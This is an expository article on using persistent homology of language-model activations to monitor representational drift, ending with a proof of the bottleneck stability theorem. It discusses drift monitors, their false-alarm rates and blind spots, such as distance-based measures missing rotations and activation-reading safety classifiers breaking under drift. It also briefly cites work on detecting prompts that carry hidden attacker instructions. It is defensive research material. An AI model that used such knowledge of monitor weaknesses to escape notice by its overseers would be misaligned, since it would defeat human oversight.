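# Persistent homology of neural activations as a monitor for representational drift, and what the bottleneck stability theorem guarantees

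## What is representational drift, and what would a monitor measure?

Representational drift is change over time in the internal activity that a neural network produces for the same inputs. It happens when a model is trained further, and it can happen without a visible change in the model's answers. A drift monitor compares the model's current internal activity with its earlier activity and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a set limit. Persistent homology, a method from topological data analysis, is one way to make that comparison. It describes the shape of the set of points that the network's activity forms.

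A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the numbers they produce are called activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its layers produces a vector, or list of activations, for every token.

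Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) provide a typical case in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*. They fine-tuned four language models, meaning they trained existing models further on a narrower dataset, and saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. At each checkpoint they ran the same 250 prompts of a given kind through the model and kept the vector for each prompt's last token at each of five layers. In Mistral-7B, the largest of the four models, that vector has 4,096 coordinates, so one layer at one checkpoint gives 250 points in a 4,096-dimensional space.

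Such a set of points, one per input, is an activation cloud, and the fixed list of prompts that produces it is the probe set. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write the cloud as a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. Row 17 belongs to prompt 17 at every checkpoint, so comparing that row across checkpoints shows how the prompt's point has moved.

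This makes drift easy to put into numbers. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, average the change in direction of each input's vector:

$$RD_t = \text{mean over } x \text{ of } \left[\,1 - \cos\big(H_0(x),\, H_t(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $H_0(x)$ is the vector for input $x$ before fine-tuning and $H_t(x)$ is the vector after $t$ training steps. The score is 0 if no vector has changed direction and 2 if every vector points the opposite way. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 10,000 invented facts about places and tracked its vectors for real entities left out of the training data. The score climbed to about 0.11 when the invented places had city-like names such as "Bergadena", and levelled off near 0.05 when the names were random identifiers. The drift was larger when the new material resembled what the model had already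 learned, which suggests that a probe set very different from the training data could show little of it.

The term "representational drift" comes from neuroscience. Researchers who record the same neurons for weeks find that single cells change which places or sounds they respond to, while the animal's task and behaviour stay the same. The similarities between the neural population's responses to different stimuli change much less. Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, recorded mice in a maze over 47 days and computed a table for each session showing how similar the brain activity was at every pair of maze positions. The tables from different sessions correlated at 0.957 on average. Machine-learning researchers use the term more broadly, for any change in a model's activations for the same inputs. The cause is usually known (more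 training), and it isn't guaranteed to preserve the similarities between the activations for different inputs.

### Changed weights and changed inputs

Activations depend on both the weights and the inputs, so a change in either can change a cloud. Representational drift comes from changes in the weights. Input shift is a change in the inputs while the weights stay fixed, as when a chatbot's users start asking about a new subject. People often call both "drift", but they require different comparisons.

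When the probe set is fixed and the weights change, each point in the old cloud is matched to the point in the new cloud for the same prompt. Unchanged weights would produce the same cloud apart from rounding error, so any sizeable difference reflects a real change in the model, though that change may not matter.

Under input shift, the point clouds being compared are unmatched. This week's 500 user queries have no natural partners among last month's 500, and samples may also differ in size. Two samples will differ somewhat even when nothing has shifted, so a monitor has to separate that ordinary variation from a real shift. Yang works on this problem in *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams*, using the vectors that a model assigns to a stream of incoming texts.

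If an operator updates a model and compares its activations on live traffic from before and after, any difference could come from the update, a change in the inputs, or both. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* attributes some apparent drift to changes in where the subject looks, which change the input. Running the same probe set through both versions of the model removes the ambiguity, at least for the prompts in the set.

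### Why look inside the model?

Testing a model's outputs is simpler than analysing its activations, and closer to what users care about. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models give different outputs for the same inputs, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final output layer accounts for the whole difference. But two models can also give similar outputs from quite different activations, so unchanged outputs are weak evidence of unchanged activations. In three of the four models that Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned, the rate of refusals on harmful prompts stayed near 2–3% while the activation clouds changed.

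Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, show that a model's behaviour can change long before its representations do. They trained transformers (the standard architecture for language models) on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. In one setting they deleted half the rules, and the models soon stopped producing the deleted rules. Internally, the models still represented a deleted rule as equivalent to its surviving synonyms, and this equivalence took orders of magnitude more training steps to decay. Luo and colleagues trace the late decay to noise that accumulates in the weight updates. The time until behaviour changed scaled with the inverse of the learning rate, and the time until the representations changed scaled with its inverse square. They found a similar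 separation in a model trained on bilingual text and then fine-tuned on one language.

During the early phase, the outputs changed and the representations barely did, so someone monitoring only the activations could have missed the change that users would notice. During the late phase, someone testing only which rules the model produced would have thought that everything had settled. A different test of outputs would have caught the late change too, because the models also became worse at predicting text in which deleted rules appeared earlier in the sequence. But someone would have had to think of that test beforehand, whereas a general measure of the activations does not require guessing which behaviour will suffer.

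Internal changes and changes in behaviour often occur together. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, fine-tuned four models on mathematics and programming and measured side effects on behaviours such as refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the evidence). Changes in the internal directions linked to these behaviours correlated with changes in the behaviours, with correlations as strong as 0.95 in absolute value. However, some behaviours worsened early in training and then partly recovered while the activations kept moving away from their starting point. A large internal distance therefore does not directly measure how much worse a model has become.

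Tracking activations also has a practical use, because some safety tools are small classifiers that read them. These classifiers are fitted to one version of the model, so drift can break them even if the model's behaviour is fine. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that such classifiers fail as training continues and concludes that anyone using them on a model still in training must recalibrate them.

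### Thresholds and error rates

A monitor needs a reference state, such as the activation cloud of a tested and approved checkpoint. It also needs a distance, meaning a single number for how far the current cloud is from the reference, and a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Its operators need to know how often it raises an alarm without a relevant change (a false alarm) and how often it fails to raise one after a relevant change (a missed change). For a given distance measure, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed changes.

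*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) shows why both rates need checking, using five common detectors of input shift. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring in which every daily batch came from the same unchanging data, so any alarm was false. The population stability index, a widely used comparison of histograms, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 29 days with batches of 100, and on an average of 1.6 days with batches of 200. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, almost never raised a false alarm, but it missed nearly all the drift that Singh introduced on purpose. That may be partly because Singh left its settings at their defaults.

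Repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, run independently on each of 30 days, has about a 79% chance of raising at least one. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect on streams of scores from language-model evaluations. A standard test at the 5% level, repeated at every new observation without correction, raised false alarms on 67% of the drift-free streams from one dataset and 75% of those from another. A method designed for continuous checking kept the false-alarm rate to 3% and detected 83% to 100% of the real changes.

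Estimating the reference from a finite sample also introduces error. In simulations using scores from deployed safety classifiers, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) found false-alarm rates of at most 0.8% when the true average score was known. Estimating that average from 500 scores raised the rate to between 1.0% and 4.5%, and using 2,000 scores lowered it to between 0.2% and 2.2%.

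A false alarm is harder to define for drift in activations. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, altered language models slightly and counted an alarm as false if accuracy on a task had fallen by less than one percentage point. One measure tested was Procrustes distance, the mismatch that remains after rotating one cloud to fit the other as closely as possible. It raised false alarms in 44% of stable cases according to the text and 38.7% according to a figure caption, compared with about 7% for Raju's own measure. In a separate analysis with the false-alarm rate held at 5%, Raju's measure detected 90.2% of the changes. But the activations had moved in many of the "false" cases. An operator who wants to know about any internal change would call those alarms correct, so a published error rate means little without its definition of a relevant change.

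### Distances between points

The choice of distance also determines which changes a monitor can detect. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared a small language model before and after fine-tuning on four separate tasks. The cosine similarity of the raw activations stayed above 0.96 throughout. The study also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few learned features, and found that the similarity of those features fell steeply as training went on.

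Persistent homology starts from the distances between the points of a single cloud. The distance matrix lists these distances, and for 250 points it covers 31,125 distinct pairs. It does not record the cloud's position or orientation. Rotations, reflections, translations and their combinations leave it unchanged because they are isometries, transformations that preserve every distance. If fine-tuning flipped the sign of every coordinate of every vector, Kaplan and colleagues' score would reach its maximum of 2, but the distance matrix would not change.

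Drift sometimes looks like a rotation. When Peters and colleagues directly compared mouse recordings from different sessions, the activity patterns correlated at only 0.334, but after the best rotation or reflection the correlation rose to 0.979. A monitor based on distances would have registered little change over those 47 days. Artificial networks can behave similarly. *Network structure stabilizes neural manifolds under representational drift* reports that when deep networks continue training after their performance has stopped improving, their activations change while the similarities between inputs largely persist. Fine-tuned language models may differ. In the experiments of *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, a rotation accounted for only about half of the drift that had disabled the classifiers, and a full repair required a change that alters distances.

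Whether a monitor should ignore isometries, such as rotations, depends on its purpose. There is a good argument for treating rotated clouds as equivalent, because which neuron carries which number is largely arbitrary and a later layer can undo a rotation. The argument fails for anything that reads activations along fixed directions, such as a fitted classifier. In *Homeostasis of a representational map in the neocortex*, Noda, Kienle and colleagues (2025) found that the pattern of similarities among 34 sounds in mouse auditory cortex stayed stable over days, but decoders fitted to one day's recordings did progressively worse on recordings from days further away. A monitor for such a classifier therefore has to check the coordinates as well as the distances.

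Persistent homology connects points in a cloud that are within a threshold distance of each other, and records when clusters merge and when loops appear and fill in as the threshold increases. This record is a persistence diagram, and the monitor compares two clouds by the distance between their diagrams. A diagram does not record which input produced which point, so the method works on both matched and unmatched clouds. With matched clouds, however, it discards the pairing that a row-by-row comparison would use.

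## How is a persistence diagram computed from activations?

Building the distance matrix behind a persistence diagram requires choosing a layer, a token whose vector will represent each prompt, and a way to measure the distance between two vectors. Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) made typical choices in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, which compares activations on ordinary prompts with those on prompts containing an attacker's hidden instructions. They used the last token's vector at a given layer, as Malhotra and colleagues did, and Euclidean (straight-line) distance.

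### From points to a growing complex

Once the distance matrix is complete, a program raises a threshold from zero. It joins two points with an edge when their distance is at most the threshold. Three points get a filled triangle once all three of their edges exist, four points get a solid tetrahedron once all six of theirs exist, and the same rule covers larger groups. Each of these pieces is called a simplex, and its dimension is one less than its number of points, so an edge has dimension 1 and a triangle has dimension 2.

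A simplicial complex is a collection of simplices that includes every face of each member. If a triangle is in the collection, so are its three edges and its three corners. Bauer (2019), in *Ripser*, a paper on the software of that name, defines the Vietoris-Rips complex (Rips complex for short) of a set of points $X$ at threshold $t$ in a way that amounts to this:

$$\mathrm{Rips}_t(X) = \{\, S \subseteq X,\ S \neq \emptyset \;:\; d(x,y) \le t \text{ for all } x, y \in S \,\}$$

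Raising $t$ only ever adds simplices, so each complex contains the ones before it. This nested sequence is the Vietoris-Rips filtration.

Take four points $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, in order around the corners of a unit square. The sides have length 1 and the diagonals have length $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.414, so the complex changes at only two thresholds. Below 1 there are four separate points. At 1 all four sides appear and form a hollow square, with no triangles yet because every triangle needs a diagonal. At 1.414 both diagonals appear, and with them all four triangles and the tetrahedron, so the hollow fills in. (The tetrahedron is just an entry for a group of four points, so it doesn't matter that the square is flat.)

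### Counting components and loops

Homology is the algebra that counts the holes in a complex. Otter, Porter and colleagues (2017), in *A roadmap for the computation of persistent homology*, define it using sets of simplices, where adding two sets cancels any simplices they share. An edge's boundary is its two endpoints, and a triangle's is its three edges. A cycle is a set of simplices whose boundaries cancel completely. The four sides of the square form a cycle because each corner is an endpoint of two sides and therefore cancels.

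Some cycles surround a hole and some do not. The three edges of a filled triangle are a cycle, but they are also the boundary of that triangle, so nothing inside them is missing. Homology therefore counts cycles modulo boundaries: it treats two cycles as the same if they differ only by a boundary. The number of independent cycles that remain in dimension $p$ is the Betti number

$$\beta_p = \dim \ker d_p - \dim \operatorname{im} d_{p+1}$$

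where $d_p$ is the map that sends each $p$-dimensional simplex to its boundary. The first term is the number of independent cycles and the second is the number of independent boundaries. $\beta_0$ counts connected components, $\beta_1$ counts loops and $\beta_2$ counts enclosed voids. For the square, the numbers are:

| Threshold | Edges | Triangles | Independent cycles of edges | Independent cycles filled by triangles | $\beta_0$ | $\beta_1$ |
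|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 to 1.414 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.414 and above | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The four triangles fill only three independent cycles because each edge belongs to two triangles, so the four boundaries add up to nothing.

Betti numbers describe one threshold at a time, so if there is one loop at threshold 2 and one at threshold 3, they do not show whether it is the same loop. Persistent homology follows each feature from one complex to the next and records the threshold where it appears (its birth) and the threshold where it merges or fills in (its death). The components form the degree-0 diagram, H0, and the loops form the degree-1 diagram, H1. (This H0 is unrelated to the vector $H_0(x)$ in Kaplan and colleagues' drift score.) Researchers often draw each feature as a bar from birth to death. The square has three H0 bars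 from 0 to 1, one H0 bar that never ends, and one H1 bar from 1 to 1.414.

### Pairing births with deaths

The program finds these bars by reducing a matrix. It lists the simplices in order of appearance, with faces before the simplices that contain them, and gives each simplex a row and a column. The column for a simplex has a 1 in the row of each simplex on its boundary. The program goes through the columns from left to right and finds the lowest 1 in each. If an earlier column has its lowest 1 in the same row, the program adds that column to the current one, which cancels the 1. It repeats this until no earlier column has its lowest 1 in the same row as the current column, or until the current column has no 1s left.

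An empty column means its simplex created a feature. If a column's lowest 1 is in row $i$, its simplex destroyed the feature that simplex $i$ created.

For the square, suppose the edges are in the order $ab$, $bc$, $cd$, $da$, $ac$, $bd$. The lowest entries of the first three columns are $b$, $c$ and $d$, so each of these sides ends one component at threshold 1. The column for $da$ contains $a$ and $d$, but $d$ is already the lowest entry of the column for $cd$. Adding the columns for $cd$, $bc$ and $ab$ in turn leaves the column for $da$ empty, so $da$ creates the loop. Nothing destroys the component that began with $a$, so its bar is infinite.

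Triangle $abc$ has the edges $ab$, $bc$ and $ac$, and the lowest is $ac$. Both $ac$ and $abc$ enter at threshold 1.414, so this pair has length zero and does not appear in the diagram. Triangle $acd$ also has $ac$ as its lowest edge. Adding the column for $abc$ to the column for $acd$ leaves the four sides of the square, which the two triangles together cover. The lowest side is $da$, so $acd$ destroys the loop that $da$ created at threshold 1.

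When several simplices arrive at once, the order in which the program lists them can affect how they are paired, but it doesn't change the births and deaths. Otter and colleagues point out that when two equally old components merge, the choice of which one died is arbitrary. In an activation cloud every component is born at 0, so no H0 bar belongs to a particular prompt.

### H0 and the minimum spanning tree

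Kruskal's algorithm computes the H0 bars without the matrix. It goes through the edges from shortest to longest and keeps an edge only if it joins two components that are still separate. The kept edges form a minimum spanning tree, which is a network that connects all the points with the smallest possible total length. Each kept edge merges two components, so it ends one H0 bar at a threshold equal to its length. Rejected edges end no bars because their endpoints are already connected, so the finite H0 deaths are exactly the edge lengths of the tree. In the square, the algorithm keeps three sides and rejects the fourth, which gives three bars ending at 1.

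*TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to a 1969 paper by Gower and Ross. The result makes H0 a form of single-linkage clustering, a standard method that repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest gap between them. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) acknowledges that the full record of H0 merges holds essentially the same information as the single-linkage tree. A persistence diagram holds less, because it keeps the distances at which clusters merged but not which points were in them. For example, four points in a straight line, each 1 from the next, have the same H0 diagram as the square.

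H0 measures the spacing between points as much as their clustering. A cloud of 250 distinct points always has 249 finite H0 bars, however many clusters it contains. Ten tight, well-separated clusters would produce nine long bars and 240 short ones. If every activation vector doubles in length, every bar does too, even though the points keep the same arrangement. Fay and colleagues found that the mean H0 death, which is the average edge length of the minimum spanning tree, was the most useful statistic for telling ordinary from attacked prompts in Mistral-7B.

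### Choices that change the diagram

Athreya and Rosen use cosine distance (1 minus the cosine, as in Kaplan and colleagues' drift score) by default, partly because the direction of an activation vector carries most of its meaning, and partly because Euclidean distances bunch together in high dimensions while cosine similarity remains stable. The second reason is weaker than it seems. Cosine distance discards the vectors' lengths, and once all vectors are scaled to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so when one set of distances bunches together, the other does too. For these scaled vectors, edges also appear in the same order under both measures, and only the birth and death values differ.

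Cosine distance also depends on where the cloud lies relative to the origin. If the unit square is centred on the origin, neighbouring corners are at right angles, and the loop lasts from 1 to 2. If its corners are at (10, 10), (11, 10), (11, 11) and (10, 11), two opposite corners lie in the same direction, so their cosine distance is 0. The diagonal between them then appears before the sides do, and there is no H1 bar. The Euclidean diagram is the same in both positions, so shifting the whole cloud can change the output of a monitor that uses cosine distance but not one that uses Euclidean distance.

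Rescaling the activations first can matter just as much. Nguyen and colleagues used the total length of the finite H0 bars to choose which layers to steer, meaning which layers should have a vector added to their activations to change the model's behaviour. Their clouds consisted of the differences between activations on paired prompts. In one version they standardised each coordinate using its mean and standard deviation, and in another they also scaled every difference to length 1. When they steered two layers of Qwen2.5-3B at once, the average probability of the desired answers was 60.9% with the layers chosen by the first version and 77.6% with those chosen by the second, compared with 64.3% without steering. On the smaller of their two Llama models, the two versions did equally well.

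Recomputing the scaling factors at every checkpoint hides uniform growth in the activations from a drift monitor, while keeping the factors from the reference checkpoint leaves that growth visible. Without rescaling, values from different layers are hard to compare. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Fay and colleagues found that the average birth of H1 bars differed between ordinary and attacked prompts by 0.0005 at layer 1 and by 18.3 at layer 32. Longer vectors in later layers probably explain part of that gap, and an alarm threshold suited to one layer would be useless at the other.

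The choice of token determines what each point represents. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last token's vector can depend on the whole prompt. Averaging (or "pooling") the vectors of all the tokens also gives one point per prompt, but usually in a different position. Athreya and Rosen used a model that labels names in news text. They took a vector for each token in 150 sentences, so one sentence contributed many points.

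The diagram also depends on the number of points. Adding a fifth point at the centre of the unit square gives four H0 bars ending at 0.707 and removes the H1 bar, because each side, when it appears at 1, immediately completes a filled triangle with the centre. More points generally mean shorter gaps between neighbours, so a monitor should compare clouds of equal size. Fay and colleagues found that the separation between ordinary and attacked prompts grew with sample size, but was almost the same at 1,000 points as at 1,500.

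The final choice is which homology degrees to compute. Athreya and Rosen compute only H0 because they want to know whether a network separates its classes, and a loop within one class doesn't affect that. Fay and colleagues also compute H1, but they report that its statistics correlate strongly with those of H0. Some correlation is expected because the edges that complete loops and the edges that merge components come from the same list of distances. In the square, for example, the loop is born at the same threshold where the components die.

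### Rips, Čech and the factor of 2

The Rips complex fills in a triangle as soon as its edges exist. The stricter Čech complex places a ball of radius $r$ around each point and includes a group of points only if all of their balls have a point in common. In Euclidean space, this guarantees that the complex has the same components, loops and voids as the region the balls cover.

The Rips and Čech filtrations can give different results for three points at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. In the Rips filtration, the edges and the triangle all appear at threshold 1, so there is no loop. In the Čech filtration, each pair of balls touches at radius 0.5 but all three meet only at radius 0.577, so a loop exists between those radii. Otter and colleagues give a bound on this difference for points in Euclidean space, where the Čech complex at radius $r$ lies inside the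 Rips complex at edge length $2r$, which lies inside the Čech complex at radius $\sqrt{2}\,r$.

The Rips complex is easier to compute because it requires only pairwise distances. In two or three dimensions, the alpha complex is an efficient alternative that has the same homology as the region covered by the balls. But its worst-case size for $N$ points in $d$ dimensions grows like $N^{d/2}$, which rules it out for vectors with thousands of coordinates.

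Čech thresholds are radii, and some authors also index the Rips filtration by radius, which halves every birth and death. The square's loop then lasts from 0.5 to 0.707. Otter and colleagues use both conventions in one article, joining points at distance at most $\epsilon$ in the opening example and at most $2\epsilon$ in the formal definition. *Fibers of point cloud persistence* (2024) states the spanning-tree result in radii, so each edge's length is twice the corresponding death value.

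The conventions are easy to mix up. In an appendix, Fay and colleagues define the Rips complex by edge length and the Čech complex by radius, then state that the Čech complex at $\epsilon$ lies inside the Rips complex at the same $\epsilon$. This is false for two points 1.5 apart, because at $\epsilon = 1$ their balls overlap and the Čech complex has an edge that the Rips complex lacks. The error doesn't affect their results, which use only Rips diagrams. But if a monitor computed its reference diagram under one convention and its current diagram under the other, every feature would seem to have doubled or halved in size.

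### Computing cost

The number of coordinates matters only when the program fills in the distance matrix. After that, the cost depends on how many simplices there are. H0 requires only edges, H1 also requires triangles, and H2 requires tetrahedra as well. If the threshold rises far enough to connect every pair of points, the counts are:

| Points | Edges | Triangles | Tetrahedra |
|---|---|---|---|
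| 250 | 31,125 | 2.6 million | 159 million |
| 4,096 | 8.4 million | 11.4 billion | 11.7 trillion |

Doubling the number of points multiplies the triangles by about 8 and the tetrahedra by about 16. In the worst case, the standard matrix reduction takes time proportional to the cube of the number of simplices.

Bauer's program, Ripser, avoids most of this work. In one test, Bauer computed diagrams up to H2 for 192 random points on a sphere. The standard method would have to reduce 56,050,096 columns, 54.9 million of them for tetrahedra. About 98% of the tetrahedron columns would end up empty after a lot of computation, and would give only the births of degree-3 features, which diagrams up to H2 don't include. Ripser uses a transposed version of the matrix, which gives the same diagram but has no columns for tetrahedra. It also skips any column known from an earlier pairing to end up empty.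 Together, these steps leave 1,161,472 columns.

Most of the remaining pairs have length zero, like $ac$ and $abc$ in the square. Of the 1,143,135 degree-2 pairs in the sphere test, only one had positive length, and it presumably represents the hollow inside the sphere. Ripser identifies most zero-length pairs with a quick check of neighbouring simplices, and it recomputes columns as needed instead of storing the whole matrix. It took 0.66 seconds and used 116 megabytes of memory on the test. The slowest of the four other programs Bauer tried took 596 seconds and used 3.4 gigabytes.

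Even so, computing a diagram from every point in a large activation dataset is infeasible. Fay and colleagues report that it was impossible for their more than 62,000 examples, which would form about 40 trillion triangles. Instead, they drew 64 random subsets of 4,096 points from each group of prompts at each layer, computed homology only up to H1, and used Ripser++, a version of Ripser for graphics processors described in *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020). Subsampling raises the statistical question of how well the subsets represent the full cloud, but a monitor with a fixed probe set of a few hundred prompts can usually avoid it by using every point. On a desktop computer, Ripser computed H0 and H1 for a benchmark set of 2,000 points in 2.4 seconds.

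## What does the bottleneck stability theorem say, and why is it true?

The bottleneck stability theorem implies that if no pairwise distance in an activation cloud changes by more than 0.1, the bottleneck distance between the old and new persistence diagrams is at most 0.1. Without such a bound, a tiny change in the activations could produce a large distance between diagrams, which would make that distance of little use to a monitor. The theorem has a short proof for finite clouds.

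### Matching two diagrams

The bottleneck distance compares two diagrams of the same degree (H0 with H0, or H1 with H1) by pairing up their points. The distance between paired points $(b, d)$ and $(b', d')$ is the change in birth or the change in death, whichever is larger. A matching's score is the largest distance within any of its pairs, and the bottleneck distance is the lowest score of any matching.

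Two diagrams often have different numbers of points, so some points may lack a partner. Botnan and Lesnick (2022), in *An Introduction to Multiparameter Persistence*, let any point stay unmatched at a cost of half its persistence. For diagrams $D$ and $E$ this gives

$$d_B(D, E) = \min_{M}\ \max\left\{\ \max_{(p,q) \in M} \max\big(|b_p - b_q|,\ |d_p - d_q|\big),\ \ \max_{p\ \text{unmatched}} \frac{d_p - b_p}{2}\ \right\}$$

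where $M$ ranges over all matchings. If $n$ is the total number of points in the two diagrams, the computation takes time proportional to at most $n^{1.5} \log n$.

Leaving a point unmatched amounts to matching it to the diagonal, where birth equals death and features last no time. For example, a loop that lasts from 1 to 1.4 vanishes if its birth rises to 1.2 and its death falls to 1.2, so each coordinate has to move by only 0.2, half the loop's persistence.

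Small changes create and destroy short-lived features. Suppose a smooth curve has one valley, and someone adds ripples that raise or lower it by at most 0.05. Each ripple can form its own small valley, which counts as a new component of the region below a rising water level. The ripple can lower the bottom of this valley by 0.05 and raise its rim by 0.05, so the new component can have a persistence of up to 0.1. The bottleneck distance counts half of that, 0.05, which is the size of the change that produced it.

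A feature that never dies can match only another feature that never dies. The full Rips filtration of any point cloud has exactly one such feature, an H0 bar that starts at 0, so matching these bars between two clouds adds nothing to the bottleneck distance.

### The theorem and its conditions

Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2007), in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams*, proved the theorem for functions. Let $f$ and $g$ assign a number to every place in the same space. The diagram $D(f)$ records the components, loops and higher-dimensional holes of the region where $f$ is at most $t$, as $t$ rises. The theorem is

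$$d_B\big(D(f), D(g)\big) \le \lVert f - g \rVert_\infty$$

where the right-hand side is the largest difference between $f$ and $g$ at any one place. If two maps of the same landscape never disagree about a height by more than 3 metres, their diagrams are at most 3 metres apart.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The space is triangulable, which means that it has the same topology as a complex of finitely many simplices.
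- Both functions are continuous.
- Both functions are tame. The homology of the region below level $t$ changes at only finitely many levels, and it is finite-dimensional at every level.

Botnan and Lesnick state a later version for any space and any two functions, provided that the homology is finite-dimensional at every level.

A Rips filtration also comes from a function. Give each simplex the threshold at which it appears, which is the length of its longest edge:

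$$f(\sigma) = \max_{x, y \in \sigma} d(x, y)$$

The Rips complex at threshold $t$ then consists of the simplices whose value is at most $t$. This function isn't continuous, because it jumps from one simplex to the next, but the theorem also holds for such functions on a finite complex as long as no simplex has a lower value than any of its faces. That condition is met here because a simplex includes all the edges of its faces, so its longest edge is at least as long as theirs.

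### The proof for a finite complex

Skraba and Turner (2021), in *Notes on an Elementary Proof for the Stability of Persistence Diagrams*, give a proof that needs only the matrix reduction described in the previous section. They start with one finite complex and two functions on its simplices, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and slide one into the other in a straight line:

$$f_t(\sigma) = (1 - t)\, f_0(\sigma) + t\, f_1(\sigma), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

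A face never has a higher value than its simplex under $f_0$ or $f_1$, so the same is true of every weighted average $f_t$ of them. Each $f_t$ therefore gives a filtration with its own diagram.

The reduction uses the values only to order the simplices, so it returns the same pairs as long as the order stays the same. If simplex $\sigma$ creates a feature and simplex $\tau$ destroys it, the corresponding point of the diagram at time $t$ is $(f_t(\sigma), f_t(\tau))$. Between times $\alpha$ and $\beta$, its birth changes by $|f_\alpha(\sigma) - f_\beta(\sigma)|$ and its death by $|f_\alpha(\tau) - f_\beta(\tau)|$. Neither can exceed $\lVert f_\alpha - f_\beta \rVert_\infty$, the largest change in the value of any simplex. Matching each point at time $\alpha$ to the point from the same pair at time $\beta$ therefore changes neither coordinate by more than this amount. The pairs include those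 of length zero, which lie on the diagonal, so the matching also covers features that appear or vanish between $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

The order changes only when the values of two simplices cross. Each value changes at a constant rate, so any two cross at most once, and $n$ simplices have at most $n(n-1)/2$ crossings. These crossings divide the slide into finitely many stretches, and the order is fixed within each one. At a crossing the two simplices are tied, and either order gives the same births and deaths, so each stretch ends with the same diagram that the next one starts from.

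It remains to add up the stretches. If they begin and end at times $0 = t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_m = 1$, then

$$d_B\big(D(f_0), D(f_1)\big) \le \sum_{i} d_B\big(D(f_{t_i}), D(f_{t_{i+1}})\big) \le \sum_{i} (t_{i+1} - t_i)\, \lVert f_0 - f_1 \rVert_\infty = \lVert f_0 - f_1 \rVert_\infty$$

The first inequality is the triangle inequality for the bottleneck distance. The second holds because a straight-line slide changes at a constant rate, so the fraction of the total change covered equals the fraction of time elapsed. This completes the proof.

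Skraba and Turner assume that no two simplices have the same value under $f_0$ or under $f_1$, and they leave ties as an exercise. Rips filtrations have many ties, because a triangle always has the same value as its longest edge. But two values that change at constant rates are either equal throughout the slide or equal at most once. A fixed rule for permanent ties, such as listing faces first, keeps the order constant between crossings.

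Three points $a$, $b$ and $c$ illustrate what happens at a crossing. The length of $ab$ stays at 1, while $bc$ grows from 1.2 to 1.4 and $ac$ shrinks from 1.4 to 1.2. At first, $bc$ connects $c$ to the other two points, so it ends an H0 bar at 1.2. That death rises to 1.3 halfway through, when $bc$ and $ac$ are equally long. After that, $ac$ is shorter and makes the connection instead, so the death falls back to 1.2. The diagram therefore moves by 0.1 and then returns. The theorem allows a distance of up to 0.2 between the initial and final diagrams, but the actual distance is 0 because the final triangle is a mirror image of the original.

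Cohen-Steiner and colleagues warn in the 2005 conference version of their paper that only the values in a persistence diagram are stable. The places that create and destroy a feature can change abruptly when two values cross. In an activation cloud, a very small change can therefore alter which prompts' points complete a loop, while the loop's birth and death values hardly move.

Their original proof is harder because it covers continuous functions. They first show that every point of one diagram lies within $\varepsilon$ of some point of the other diagram or of the diagonal, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between $f$ and $g$. This doesn't yet give a one-to-one matching, because ten points in one diagram could all lie close to a single point in the other. They get the matching by approximating $f$ and $g$ with piecewise linear functions and moving from one to the other in small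 steps, much as Skraba and Turner do.

### Matched clouds

Suppose a model gives the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for a probe set at one checkpoint and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ at a later one. The two clouds have the same list of possible simplices, so the proof applies directly, and we only need to find how much the value of a simplex can change.

Let $\delta$ be the largest change in any pairwise distance. The longest edge of a simplex cannot grow by more than $\delta$, even if a different edge becomes the longest, because every edge was at most as long as the old longest edge and grew by at most $\delta$. By the same reasoning in reverse, it cannot shrink by more than $\delta$. The bottleneck distance is therefore at most $\delta$.

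Moving the points limits $\delta$ in turn. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two points changes by at most the sum of their two moves. Together these facts give

$$d_B \ \le\ \max_{i,j} \big|\, d(x_i, x_j) - d(y_i, y_j) \,\big| \ \le\ 2 \max_i d(x_i, y_i)$$

The factor of 2 arises because both ends of an edge can move, possibly in opposite directions. The bound holds in every homology degree and does not depend on the number of points or coordinates. If none of 250 vectors moves by more than 0.3, the bottleneck distance is at most 0.6, whether the vectors have two coordinates or 4,096.

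With cosine distance, the bottleneck distance is still at most the largest change in any pairwise distance. Cosine distance doesn't obey the triangle inequality, but *Persistence stability for geometric complexes* (Chazal, de Silva and Oudot, 2013) points out that its stability proofs for Rips filtrations never use that inequality. However, the bound in terms of how far the points move fails. If a vector moves from (0.01, 0) to (−0.01, 0), it travels only 0.02, but its cosine distance from (1, 0) jumps from 0 to 2.

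### Stretching the square

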